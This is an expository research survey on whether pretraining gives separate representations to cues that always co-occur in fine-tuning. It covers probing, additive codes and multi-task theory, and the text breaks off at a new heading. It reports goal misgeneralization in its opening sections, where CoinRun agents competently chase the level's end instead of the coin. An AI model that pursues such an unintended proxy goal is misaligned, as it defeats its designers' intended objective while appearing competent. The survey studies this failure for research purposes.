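# Pretraining as a source of separate representations for cues that always co-occur in fine-tuning

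## What does it mean to say that pretraining separates cues that fine-tuning merges?

CoinRun is a simple platform game that researchers use to train and test artificial agents. Software generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. The agent starts at the left of each level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin, which ends the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the far right, against the end wall. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network step by step so that it collects more reward. Over 200 million time steps, the agents learned to play well from only the pixels on the screen. When the researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable spot, the agents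 still got past the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

A cue is any property of the input that a model can use to decide what to do. The training levels contained two cues, the coin and the end of the level. The two always occurred together, so an agent that followed either one would have earned the same reward. The designers' intended goal was to get the coin, but the agents' behaviour fitted the proxy goal of getting to the end. A level with the coin halfway along is a conflict input because the two cues call for different actions.

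Those agents began as networks with random weights and had never processed anything but CoinRun. Developers of most current AI systems first train a model on a large, varied body of data, such as text and images from the web (pretraining), and then train it further on a particular task (fine-tuning). Web images show coins in purses and fountains, and corridors that end without a coin. A model that has learned from such images might already represent "coin" and "end of the level" as different things before it plays CoinRun. Narrow fine-tuning, on one task with little variety, would then merge the cues only in the sense that they always appear together in its data. The earlier distinction may not survive fine-tuning, and if it does, it may not change what the agent does.

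### How a competent agent ends up with the wrong goal

The CoinRun result is an instance of goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say this occurs when a learning system trained on correct feedback acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. In one of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was not goal misgeneralization because the agent no longer acted competently. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent did show goal misgeneralization, because it competently followed the new bot and received negative reward.

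The definition also requires that the model be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, a condition that bears on pretraining. Shah and colleagues provisionally take this to mean that a little further tuning would bring out that capability. If an agent could not see coins, its failure would be one of capability, not of goal. "Goal" here means only that the behaviour looks like good performance of some task, and implies no claim about the inside of the network.

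Such failures are possible because two settings of a network's weights can score equally well in training but behave differently afterwards. The setting that training reaches depends on chance and on inductive biases, which are the tendencies of the network and the training method to favour some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues observed such a bias in a maze game. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape, though the training data favoured neither.

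The obvious remedy is to change the training data. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, so the network was able to learn about coins. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) changes the training objective. It proves that agents trained to do well on average can misgeneralize, whereas agents that minimise their worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) do not, although current methods do not always find such agents. Both remedies need training levels in which the cues appear separately. Pretraining is interesting because its data might already separate the cues, even when the task's designers have not noticed that the training levels never do.

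In the CoinRun experiment, even agents that had only encountered the coin at the end of the level picked it up more often than a policy blind to coins would by accident. It is therefore slightly too strong to say they "ignored" the coin, and their behaviour alone doesn't show what they encoded about it. The proxy was also narrower than "reach the end". When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent kept running through it in all 114 cases in which it got there. "Level end" is a convenient name for a bundle of cues, including the wall and the rightward direction, and real tasks will usually contain such bundles too.

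### Three grades of separation

Each layer of a network turns the input into a list of numbers, called activations. To find out what these encode, researchers often train a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations with the weights fitted to predict some property of the input. A property that a probe can recover is called decodable. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings.

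Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, applied linear classifiers to a problem much like CoinRun's. For example, if a model is trained on red squares and blue circles, the right answer for a blue square is undefined. Their experiment used photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with bird and background matching in 95% of the training images. They trained linear classifiers on activations near the output to predict bird and background together, using data in which all four combinations were equally common. The combinations were far easier to tell apart in pretrained networks than in networks of the same design without pretraining.

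That is evidence of separation, but "separate" can mean several things. Let *c* be 1 when the coin is in view and 0 when it isn't, let *e* be the same for the end wall, and let *h*(*c*, *e*) be the network's typical activations in each of the four cases. We idealise slightly by treating *c* and *e* as equal on every training screen.

The weakest grade of separation is that both cues are decodable: one probe reads *c* correctly in all four cases and another reads *e*.

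A stronger grade gives each cue a direction of its own, so that the activations add up:

*h*(*c*, *e*) ≈ *h*₀ + *c*·*u* + *e*·*v*

Here *u* is the change that the coin makes and *v* the change that the wall makes. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, call this linear factorisation. In the ideal case *u* and *v* are also orthogonal, so moving along one does not change the reading of the other. Decodability guarantees neither linear factorisation nor orthogonality. Suppose a pair of activations is (0, 0) with neither cue, (1, 0) with the coin alone, (0, 1) with the wall alone and (5, 3) with both. The first number is above zero only when the coin is present, and the second only when the wall is, so both cues can be decoded without error. But the coin adds (1, 0) when the wall is absent and (5,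 2) when it is present, so no single vector represents the coin.

The most demanding grade is independent control, in which a researcher can change one cue inside the network without changing the other. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests this with facts about cities. The researchers run a language model on a sentence about Tokyo, take the part of its activations that supposedly holds the continent, and copy it into a run on "Paris is in the continent of". If the model now answers "Asia", that part does encode the continent. They make the same swap while the model completes "People in Paris speak", and the answer should still be "French". One score measures how often the swap changes the attribute it should change, another measures how often it leaves the others unchanged, and their average measures how well the attributes are separated. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some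 pairs of attributes may not be fully separable in a given model.

Being able to decode information from a network does not show that the information controls the network's behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, warn against drawing conclusions too readily from the mere presence of information in a network. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the internal features that a truth probe weighted most heavily with those to which a language model's true-or-false answers were most sensitive, and found that the two sets overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features from the overlap flipped up to 27% of the answers, while deleting the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026)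 reports a similar failure in a toy network, where ordinary least-squares probes decoded a quantity along directions that the network did not use, though suitably regularised probes were largely faithful.

In CoinRun, if a fine-tuned agent steers by the wall alone, its movements cannot be used to test independent control. Changing its internal representation of the coin will not change how it moves, even if the network represents the coin separately from the wall. The experimenter needs another output that depends on the coin, such as the answer to a question about where the coin is.

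The fine-tuning data alone can't test any grade of separation, because they contain only *h*(0, 0) and *h*(1, 1). A probe trained for the coin and another trained for the wall get the same labels on the same screens, so they end up as the same probe, and their perfect accuracy is no evidence of separation. The data also determine only the sum *u* + *v*, not the individual directions. If the sum is (1, 1), the coin may account for the first number and the wall for the second, or the wall may account for both and the coin for nothing. Swapping activations between two training screens doesn't help, because it changes both cues or neither. The cues disagree along the difference direction, *u* − *v*, and perfectly co-occurring data never vary along it. Any test therefore needs conflict inputs from outside the fine-tuning data.

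### Four claims that can fail separately

The case for expecting help from pretraining is a chain of four claims:

1. The two cues varied independently in the pretraining data, or at least often appeared apart.
2. The pretrained model therefore represents them separately, in one of the grades above.
3. Narrow fine-tuning leaves the distinction in place.
4. The distinction affects which goal the fine-tuned model follows, or developers can make it do so.

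The first claim may not hold for CoinRun. Coins appear in many settings, but platform games commonly put the prize at the end of the level, so footage of them may repeat CoinRun's correlation. Even varied data might not produce separate representations if the pretraining task can be done well without them. Fine-tuning also changes the weights that hold the distinction. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that fine-tuning updates cannot distinguish the part of the training signal that makes the task learnable from a part that merely correlates with it.

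The last claim does not follow from the one before it, because a model can still distinguish coin from wall after fine-tuning without being able to go for the coin. Suppose that fine-tuning leaves the network untouched and only fits a linear classifier on top of it, so the distinction is preserved. The classifier receives two kinds of example, *h*₀ with neither cue and *h*₀ + *u* + *v* with both, where *u* is the shift in activations from the coin and *v* the shift from the wall. The most natural boundary lies halfway between them, at right angles to *u* + *v*. The score for a screen with the coin and no wall is then half of |*u*|² − |*v*|², so the classifier's output depends on which cue moves the activations further. If that is the wall, the agent heads for the wall, even though the coin remains perfectly decodable.

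Real models behave much like this. The LessWrong post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes 1,326 tests of which of two paired text properties a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, relies on. In one test, the model learned to separate Spanish code from English prose. When it was then given Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language. The post also covers probes trained on the unmodified model's activations, where fine-tuning cannot have erased anything. The probes still tended to rely on one property, and to a good approximation it was the one that shifted the average activations more. Full fine-tuning followed that rule less closely.

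Earlier work is consistent with this. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) cites a finding by Hermann and Lampinen that when two image features are equally predictive, networks typically come to favour the one that was easier to decode linearly before training. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a language model's use of a feature depends on how easily a probe can extract it after pretraining and on the evidence for it in the fine-tuning data. If two cues always co-occur in that data, the evidence for each is equal, so the model's preference would depend on which is easier to extract.

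In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the most direct evidence that a model can represent a cue without preferring it. They pretrained twelve versions of the language model RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words, and compared them with the public version, which had seen about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned the models on sentences whose labels fitted two rules equally well, one grammatical (is the main verb in the "-ing" form?) and one superficial (does "the" come before "a"?). Models with little pretraining could learn the grammatical rule when it was the only one that fitted the labels, so they did represent the feature. When both rules fitted, they mostly learned the superficial one. Only the public model favoured the grammatical rule with some regularity. The experiment does not show whether the grammatical feature was still intact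 inside the models that learned the superficial rule, because the researchers tested for the feature in separately fine-tuned copies.

Pretrained distinctions can still affect how a model generalises after fine-tuning. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) finds that when a probe can read a relation linearly in the pretrained model, new relations built on it generalise better after fine-tuning, even after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts. People can also get a model to use a distinction it would otherwise neglect. Tamkin and colleagues chose which images to label by how uncertain their bird classifiers were about them. With pretrained classifiers, this method picked out images with mismatched birds and backgrounds, and needed up to five times fewer labels than random selection. Without pretraining, it gave no benefit or made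 performance worse. In the experiment with Spanish code and English prose, stating in the fine-tuning prompt that the task was to distinguish code from prose was enough to make the model sort by code.

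## Why would varied training data give each cue its own representation?

Colour and shape are a simpler pair of cues than coin and wall. Suppose a network is trained on red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles in equal numbers, and must output both the colour and the shape of each. If it has merged the two cues into a single internal feature with two values, that feature sorts the four kinds of picture into two groups, and the network must give the same pair of answers for every picture in a group. If the feature follows colour, the network gets every colour right but only half the shapes, for a total of six of the eight answers. No other grouping does better. With a separate feature for each cue, the network gets all eight right. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors, so on these data it pushes the network towards representing the cues separately.

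If the data contain only red squares and blue circles, the merged feature gets everything right and there is no pressure to separate colour from shape. Between these extremes, the pressure depends on how many pictures are mismatched. When colour and shape match in 95% of pictures, a network that merges them gets one of its two answers wrong in the other 5%. These errors add only a little to the loss, but training keeps penalising them.

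What a network learns to represent depends on what it is trained to predict, as well as on its training data. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) analyzes this for language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A model that predicts optimally must keep any information about the preceding text that affects the probabilities of the next token, but may drop the rest. Training on varied data therefore doesn't require a network to represent a difference that affects none of its predictions.

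The argument so far shows only that the cues are decodable. A network could answer both questions with four units, one for each kind of picture, and a probe could read "red" by adding the two red units. But a probe trained to tell red from blue on squares alone would rely entirely on the two square units, so it would fail on circles. With linear factorisation, in which each cue adds its own vector, the same probe would work on circles too. It takes a further argument to explain why a network would learn that arrangement rather than a lookup table.

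### Three combinations determine the fourth

Suppose that representations do add, and that a network's average activations are (1, 1) for a blue square, (3, 1) for a red square and (1, 4) for a blue circle. Going from blue to red adds (2, 0), and going from square to circle adds (0, 3). A red circle must then give (3, 4), even if nobody has ever shown the network one:

red circle = red square + blue circle − blue square

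The vectors for "blue" and "square" cancel, leaving "red" plus "circle".

With only red squares and blue circles, the only comparison available is (3, 1) − (1, 4) = (2, −3). This is the sum of the colour difference and the shape difference, and as with coin and wall, the data don't determine how to divide it between the two. A red circle could give (3, 4) as before, or it could give (3, 1), the same as a red square, if colour accounts for the whole difference.

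With more colours and shapes, the subtraction can use a chain of seen combinations, each sharing a colour or shape with the next. An unseen combination is predictable whenever such a chain links its colour to its shape. For ten colours and ten shapes, 19 well-chosen combinations out of 100 are enough to link every colour to every shape. If each colour appears only with its own shape, the ten combinations have no colour or shape in common, so no chain connects them.

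Word embeddings, which are vectors computed from how often words occur near one another, are a well-known example of this arithmetic. In many of them, "king" − "man" + "woman" lands close to "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) explains this additive pattern by deriving it from a model in which each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, and these attributes determine which words occur together. The pattern also persists in real embeddings when researchers delete every word pair that belongs to the relation from the corpus, so the rest of the vocabulary must be enough to determine the direction for gender. Word embeddings are much simpler than the activations of a deep network, but they show that additive structure can arise from the statistics of text without anyone labelling the attributes.

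### What more combinations do, and what more images do not

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) systematically varied the training combinations to test whether image networks learn an additive code. They used two cues with *n* possible values each and trained a network on *k* combinations per value, or *nk* of the *n*² combinations. They tested it on the rest. The training combinations form a ring. With *k* = 2, the first colour appears with the first and second shapes, the second colour with the second and third, and so on until the last colour, which appears with the last and first shapes. With *k* = 1, each colour appears with only one shape, so the cues co-occur perfectly.

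The networks were ResNet-50s, a standard design for image recognition. They started from random weights and had to name both cues. The images included coloured handwritten digits, simple 3D scenes and animals against different backgrounds. The researchers picked the best version of each network by its accuracy on the test combinations themselves, which inflates the networks' scores and makes their failures stronger evidence than their successes.

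With three values per cue and two combinations for each, the networks were almost perfect on the combinations they had seen, but their accuracy at recognising digits in unseen colours fell by around 78%. In every dataset, accuracy fell by only 3% to 17% for at least one cue, but by far more for others.

Uselis and colleagues found that training on more images of the same combinations barely improved accuracy on unseen ones. With *n* = 3 and *k* = 1, they used between 7,500 and 30,000 images, and up to 120,000 for two of the datasets, but accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60–80% below accuracy on seen ones. The worked example predicts this, since with *k* = 1 every new image carries the same two labels in the same pairing. Training on more combinations did help. On 60,000 images of coloured digits, accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 66% when each digit appeared in four of ten colours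 to 95% when it appeared in eight.

Uselis and colleagues trained probes on the networks' activations for balanced data that included all combinations, and measured how well they could reproduce those activations by adding one vector for each cue's value. They describe three phases across networks trained on increasingly varied data. When training covered up to about 10% of the combinations, even the balanced probes identified the cues with less than 80% accuracy, and the networks did no better than chance on unseen combinations. Between 25% and 75%, the probes could fully decode both cues and the networks' accuracy on unseen combinations reached 60–80%, but the additive structure was only beginning to form. Above 75%, the sums explained more than 80% of the variation in activations, the vectors for the two cues were nearly orthogonal, and accuracy on unseen combinations passed 90% on most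 datasets.

The middle phase is a real example of cues that are decodable but not additive. The first phase is more worrying for agents trained from scratch, because it suggests that a network trained on co-occurring cues may encode one of them poorly as well as neglect it. The first phase also fits the "diversity hypothesis" from research on CoinRun agents, which links interpretable features to varied training levels. However, the percentages do not transfer directly to coin and wall, because with two values per cue, perfectly co-occurring data already cover half of the four combinations.

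Uselis and colleagues also proved that once a network has an additive code, two combinations per cue value are enough to build a linear classifier that gets every unseen combination right. The theorem assumes that the features factorise linearly over all combinations, including the unseen ones, and that the vectors for the cue values are as independent of one another as centring allows. The proof averages the activations for each seen combination, subtracts the overall mean, and solves the resulting 2*n* equations for the individual vectors. One equation is redundant because the combinations form a closed ring, but the centred vectors for each cue sum to zero, which supplies the missing condition.

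The figure of two combinations per value depends on that ring. Suppose red and blue things are always squares or circles, while green and yellow things are always stars or triangles. Each value again appears in two combinations, but no chain of combinations links red to star. More importantly, the theorem assumes the additive code, so it can't explain where the code comes from. In the experiments, networks needed far more than two combinations per value to develop an additive code.

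Pretrained networks might already have an additive code. The researchers froze four of them and recovered a vector for each cue value from two combinations per value, as in the proof. For every dataset, the best network classified at least one cue with over 90% accuracy on unseen combinations, but no network reached the perfect accuracy that a fully additive code would give. CLIP, which learned to match web images with their captions, was best on colours. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, was best on shape, scale and orientation.

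They also trained ordinary probes on some combinations and tested them on others. The table gives the percentage accuracies for a set of abstract shapes they drew for the purpose.

| Frozen network | Linear probe, 25% of combinations seen | Non-linear probe, 25% seen | Linear probe, 93% seen | Non-linear probe, 93% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on labelled photographs | 59 | 55 | 79 | 82 |
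| DINO, ResNet-50 | 60 | 67 | 80 | 92 |
| DINO, large transformer | 68 | 70 | 86 | 95 |
| CLIP, large transformer | 61 | 64 | 76 | 84 |

Across the datasets, every pretrained network did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, so pretraining helps. But the linear probes kept improving as they saw more combinations, whereas they would have needed only a small share of them if the features had been additive. Later measurements on large pretrained encoders add detail to these findings and are consistent with them.

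### How many questions a network must answer

Another line of research lets the underlying variables vary freely and changes the number of tasks a network must learn. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, illustrate the aim with an animal that has learned to tell red berries from blue ones of one shape and should be able to do the same for berries of another shape. Their networks received inputs built from *D* = 5 underlying variables, scrambled so that each input unit responded only to particular combinations of values, and had to solve *P* yes-or-no tasks at once. Each task divided the space of variables with a randomly chosen flat boundary, so a typical task depended on a mixture of variables, just as whether a berry is ripe might depend on both its colour and its firmness.

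Johnston and Fusi tested the result by training a linear classifier on half of the space and applying it to the other half. A network trained on one task collapsed its representation onto a single line, which kept little information beyond the answer. As the number of tasks passed the number of variables, the representation spread into more dimensions. With eight tasks, the classifier exceeded 90% accuracy on the half it wasn't trained on. With nine, a linear regression could also recover the values of the variables in that half (*r*² above 0.8). Training by reinforcement learning gave similar results with about ten tasks.

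Johnston and Fusi explain this by the number of directions along which the correct answers vary. Let *x* be the list of *D* variables and *A* the *P* × *D* matrix of weights for *P* tasks, so that the correct answers are sign(*Ax*). Whether there are ten answers or a hundred, they all depend on the same five variables, and Johnston and Fusi show that they vary mainly along min(*P*, *D*) directions. Training pulls the network's last hidden layer towards a linear transformation of the answers, so those directions come to dominate it. If *P* is smaller than *D*, there are too few directions for each variable to have its own. The derivation uses a simplified network with linear outputs and treats the random tasks as nearly orthogonal, so it gives good reason to expect an additive code but doesn't guarantee one.

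The tasks also have to share some structure. When Johnston and Fusi divided the space into cells and assigned each cell to "yes" or "no" at random, the additive code did not appear, because learning one such task helps little with the next. The code still appeared when a network learned 15 ordinary tasks alongside 45 random ones. Johnston and Fusi expect a variable that no task uses to remain in the activations, but not in an additive form.

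Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, turn the condition on the number of tasks into a theorem. Their network receives *t* noisy observations of a point in *D*-dimensional space and has to give, for each of several flat boundaries, the probability that the point lies beyond it. If the network's probabilities are correct, each one reveals a distance:

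*p* = Φ(*d*√*t* / *σ*)

Here *d* is the distance from the best estimate of the point to the boundary, *σ* is the size of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probability of 84% puts the estimate about one standard error beyond the boundary. In two dimensions, one distance confines the estimate to a line, and the distance to a second boundary at a different angle narrows it to a point. In *D* dimensions, locating the estimate takes at least *D* tasks, whose boundaries must together test every direction.

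Since the probabilities are computed from the network's internal state, that state must contain the estimate. With the usual S-shaped output function, a linear probe can approximately recover the estimate from that state. The theorem guarantees orthogonal directions only when random tasks greatly outnumber the variables. It does not require any task to isolate a variable, so two tasks that both mix colour and shape are enough if they mix them in different proportions.

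The theorem makes strong assumptions about optimal probabilities, flat boundaries and the presence of noise. Without noise, the correct probabilities are all 0 or 1 and carry no information about distance from the boundaries, and the recurrent network that Vafidis and colleagues trained on noiseless inputs did not develop the same representation. Their experiments otherwise support the theorem. A linear decoder fitted on three quarters of a two-dimensional space recovered the variables in the remaining quarter with a median *r*² of 0.96. Small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, did almost perfectly once there were as many tasks as variables.

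In one of these experiments, which closely resembles the problem of co-occurring cues, Vafidis and colleagues made the two variables increasingly correlated during training and tested the decoder on uncorrelated ones. Performance stayed high up to a correlation of 0.97 and dropped sharply at exactly 1. A little independent variation seems to help a lot, as it did in CoinRun when the coin was placed randomly in 2% of the levels.

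Which extreme combinations of cue values occur in the data may matter more than how correlated the cues are. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) finds this in networks whose activity cannot be negative and is penalised. A neuron that responds to a mixture of two cues needs a constant offset to keep its activity from going negative. If both cues sometimes reach their lowest values together, that offset is *b*₁ + *b*₂, where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the offsets two separate neurons would need. The mixed neuron's offset then adds a penalty of (*b*₁ + *b*₂)², which is more than the *b*₁² + *b*₂² for separate neurons. If the two lowest values never occur together, a smaller offset is enough, and the mixed neuron can have the smaller penalty. In one example, removing a single data point changed the optimum from separate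 neurons to mixed ones. Linear factorisation requires only separate directions, not separate neurons, so a network can mix cues within neurons and still have an additive code.

The last few results concern quantities on a scale, but colours and shapes also come in categories. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) proves a corresponding result for categories. The result requires at least as many tasks as there are category values in total, which is four for two colours and two shapes. It also requires a layer built in advance to match the categories, and ordinary pretrained models have no such layer.

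### Does predicting web text or images meet the conditions?

The number of tasks is probably the easiest condition to satisfy. A language model gives a probability to every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and its training rewards accurate probabilities, as the theorem of Vafidis and colleagues requires. They suggest that language-model pretraining fits their framework well. Text is also ambiguous enough that most of those probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. It is unknown whether the boundaries are even roughly flat, although Johnston and Fusi found that moderately curved ones still gave largely additive codes. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) analyses when next-token prediction allows the concepts behind a text to be recovered. Its result also depends on assumptions about how tokens relate to concepts, and holds only up to a class of equivalent solutions.

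A more serious doubt is that predicting text tends to require answering one question at a time, and the context indicates which. Vafidis and colleagues trained a recurrent network on two tasks, with a signal indicating which one to perform. It learned a separate mechanism for each task, and they could not decode the two variables from its activity. Johnston and Fusi's network still learned separate representations when each training example gave feedback on only one task, though it needed 11 to 14 tasks instead of eight or nine. However, it had no signal indicating which task was coming.

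The experiment closest to real text supports the optimistic view. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers to complete strings such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which gives the distance between two cities identified only by number. There were 5,075 cities and seven kinds of query, and each string named its kind, so a model could have built a separate mechanism for each. But for most kinds of query, training on that kind alone made the cities' coordinates linearly decodable, probably because finding a city's distance to every other city involves thousands of different questions. Models trained on two or three kinds developed more similar representations than models trained on one, even when they shared no kind of query. In the model trained on all seven, the directions of greatest variation already formed a recognisable world map. However,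 Park's queries all depend on the same two coordinates, and web text is much less regular.

The weakest point in this explanation is how many combinations of cues the training data covers. Uselis and colleagues counted adjective–noun pairs in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, and found that most possible pairs never occur. Even ordinary words such as "melted" and "apple" rarely or never appear together. Few pairs of cues on the web will therefore appear in close to 75% of their possible combinations, the level at which the researchers' own networks became additive. Chains of shared values require much less coverage, and common cues such as colour probably have them, but a pair of cues that appears in only one genre of image may not.

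The information a pretraining task requires matters just as much for images. Johnston and Fusi passed pictures of chairs and simple shapes through a network that had learned to name the objects in photographs. Its features did not represent the objects' positions additively. An additive code appeared once they trained further layers on tasks that depended on position. Naming a chair does not require knowing where it stands, and "at the right-hand end" is the kind of cue that competes with the coin.

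## How well do large pretrained models separate cues, and where do they fail?

Pretrained image networks still encode position. *Sophon* (2026) reports that linear probes on the middle layers of frozen networks could distinguish spatial directions, such as left and right, with about 85% accuracy. Results were similar for CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which, like CLIP, was trained on captioned images. In their 2026 study of vision encoders (networks that turn an image into a vector), Uselis and colleagues tested whether cues such as position, colour and shape also have their own directions.

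### How closely the cues add up

Uselis and colleagues consider a frozen encoder with a linear readout for each cue, trained on only some combinations of the cues. They require the readouts to be right about every unseen combination and to make the same predictions regardless of which combinations they were trained on. For yes-or-no cues and standard training, they prove that this is possible only if the activations factorise linearly and the vectors for different cues are orthogonal. These two properties are also sufficient.

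With two cues, the theorem covers training on any three of the four combinations. It isn't enough for the cues' vectors to add, however. Suppose the coin adds (1, 0) and the wall adds (1, 1), so the activations are (0, 0) with neither, (1, 0) with the coin, (1, 1) with the wall and (2, 1) with both. If a coin detector is trained on every case except the wall alone, standard training approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which lies where the first number is 0.5. The detector then mistakes a wall on its own for a coin. If the wall added (0, 1) instead, the same boundary would get all four cases right.

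The researchers find the vector for each cue value in a real encoder by using image sets that contain every combination of cue values. They subtract the overall average from each image's activations, then average the results over images that share a value, such as all red ones. Since red things come in every shape equally often, the contributions of the shapes cancel.

The next step is to add up the vectors for each image's cue values and compare the sum with the image's actual activations:

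*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the sums) / (squared distance of the activations from their average)

A score of 1 means that the sums reproduce the activations exactly. The researchers call their version projected *R*² because they first project the activations onto the directions that linear probes for the cues use, which discards information about anything else in the image. They also rescale the activations so that a few directions with large variation can't dominate the score.

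Small sets of combinations can score well by chance. The earlier example of activations that don't add up, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, 3), has an *R*² of 0.78 before any projection or rescaling. Four random points would average 0.67. The image sets in the study have many more combinations, so a high score by chance is less likely, but the scores still need a baseline.

Encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families had similar projected *R*² values, from 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for the random baseline. Separate vectors for the cues therefore account for roughly half of the relevant variation in these encoders. The vectors for different cues were close to orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12 (an angle of about 84 degrees). In an encoder with random weights, the average similarity was 0.32 (about 71 degrees), so training brings the vectors closer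 to orthogonal.

Encoders with a higher projected *R*² were more accurate on unseen combinations. The researchers trained probes on 10% of the combinations, tested them on a different 10%, and found this relationship in all three image sets they plotted. It held when they varied the share of combinations used for training from 0.1% to 99.9%. This is a correlation across models, so better pretraining might improve both scores without one causing the other.

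One of their examples resembles the problem of separating an object from its place. In DINOv3, changing the shape of a simple figure moved the activations in one nearly constant direction, and changing its height in the picture moved them in another, almost at right angles to the first. For more natural scenes, *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) compares the embedding of an object in front of a background with the embeddings of the object and background alone. In CLIP and SigLIP 2, the object and background embeddings combine nearly linearly to form the embedding of the whole scene. The background remains strongly encoded, which may explain why these models often make errors based on it.

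In a scene with several objects, an encoder may represent a coin, an enemy, left and right without representing which object is where. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) tests this for CLIP and DINOv2 with a probe that multiplies concept vectors. With enough training data, the probe recovered the individual concepts, but its accuracy at recognising which concepts belonged to the same object stayed near zero. Other kinds of probe might do better, but an encoder could have a clean direction for "coin" and another for "right-hand side" without having a usable representation of "the coin is on the right".

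### Entanglement that a linear map can undo

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tried to remove background information from the features of frozen image networks. They trained linear classifiers to tell land birds from water birds on Waterbirds, the dataset Tamkin and colleagues also used, in which most birds are pictured on matching backgrounds. With a pretrained ResNet-50, the classifier got 83.1% of all test images right, but only 60.2% for the hardest combination of bird and background (its worst-group accuracy).

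They first tried to fix this by deleting neurons. They scored each neuron by how much its activity depended on pixels of the bird rather than the background, and kept only the most bird-focused neurons. Keeping 100 of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons raised worst-group accuracy to 67.7%. The gain disappeared if they first rotated the activations at random, so some individual neurons specialise in birds or backgrounds. In DINOv2 they found no distinct background neurons, and deleting neurons made the classifier worse.

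Darbinyan and colleagues got much better results with a linear map trained to split the activations into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background and a remainder. A classifier that used only the bird part of ResNet-50's features reached 78.7%, or 81.7% when they kept just the 20 main directions of that part. Linear classifiers trained on images with equally many land and water backgrounds averaged 82.9%.

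A linear map followed by a linear classifier is a linear classifier, so the original features already allowed a classifier nearly as good as the one trained on balanced data. Ordinary training on correlated data failed to find it. This is evidence that bird and background were largely separable in the pretrained network, even though many neurons mixed them. However, finding the map required background labels and enough copies of the mismatched images to make all four combinations of bird and background equally common. If the cues always co-occurred, there would be no mismatched images to copy.

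### Features that never form

No linear map can recover a cue that the network doesn't encode. In *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) argue that networks often fail to encode a cue because, having already encoded one feature, they gain little from learning a competing feature with similar information. They call this an information saturation bottleneck.

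Their theoretical example has two features and four kinds of input. Inputs at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) belong to one class, and inputs at (0, 1) and (0, −1) belong to the other. No straight line separates the classes, so the best linear classifier misclassifies the rarest kind of input and needs only one feature to classify the other three. If (0, −1) is the rarest, for instance, the rule "second feature below 0.5" classifies the rest correctly. Neural network training tends to favour solutions that use few features, so the network may never learn the first feature, even though some of the tasks mixed in its training data require it.

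Yang and colleagues mostly reinterpret published results for their evidence from real networks. In one experiment, Zhang and Bottou trained four copies of ResNet-50 on the same labelled photographs, with different random seeds, and joined their features together. The combination was barely more accurate on the original task than a single network of the same total size (78.2% against 77.6%). The gap was larger when they trained linear classifiers on the frozen features to identify species of plants and animals (46.6% against 37.3%). The four copies had apparently learned different features that were interchangeable for the original task but not for the new one.

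Yang and colleagues then repeated the comparison with roughly equal total training. Five networks, each trained for 80,000 steps, scored 46.2% on the species task, compared with 33.7% for one network trained for 450,000 steps.

A single network may still contain the features that seem to be missing in these results, but in a form that a linear classifier can't use. Most of the evidence also comes from networks trained to give each photograph one label. Predicting captions or text depends on many more distinctions, so fewer features should be redundant. But the problem also appears in self-supervised networks, which learn without labels. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which joining several of these networks also improved performance on new tasks.

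### Pretraining data have correlations of their own

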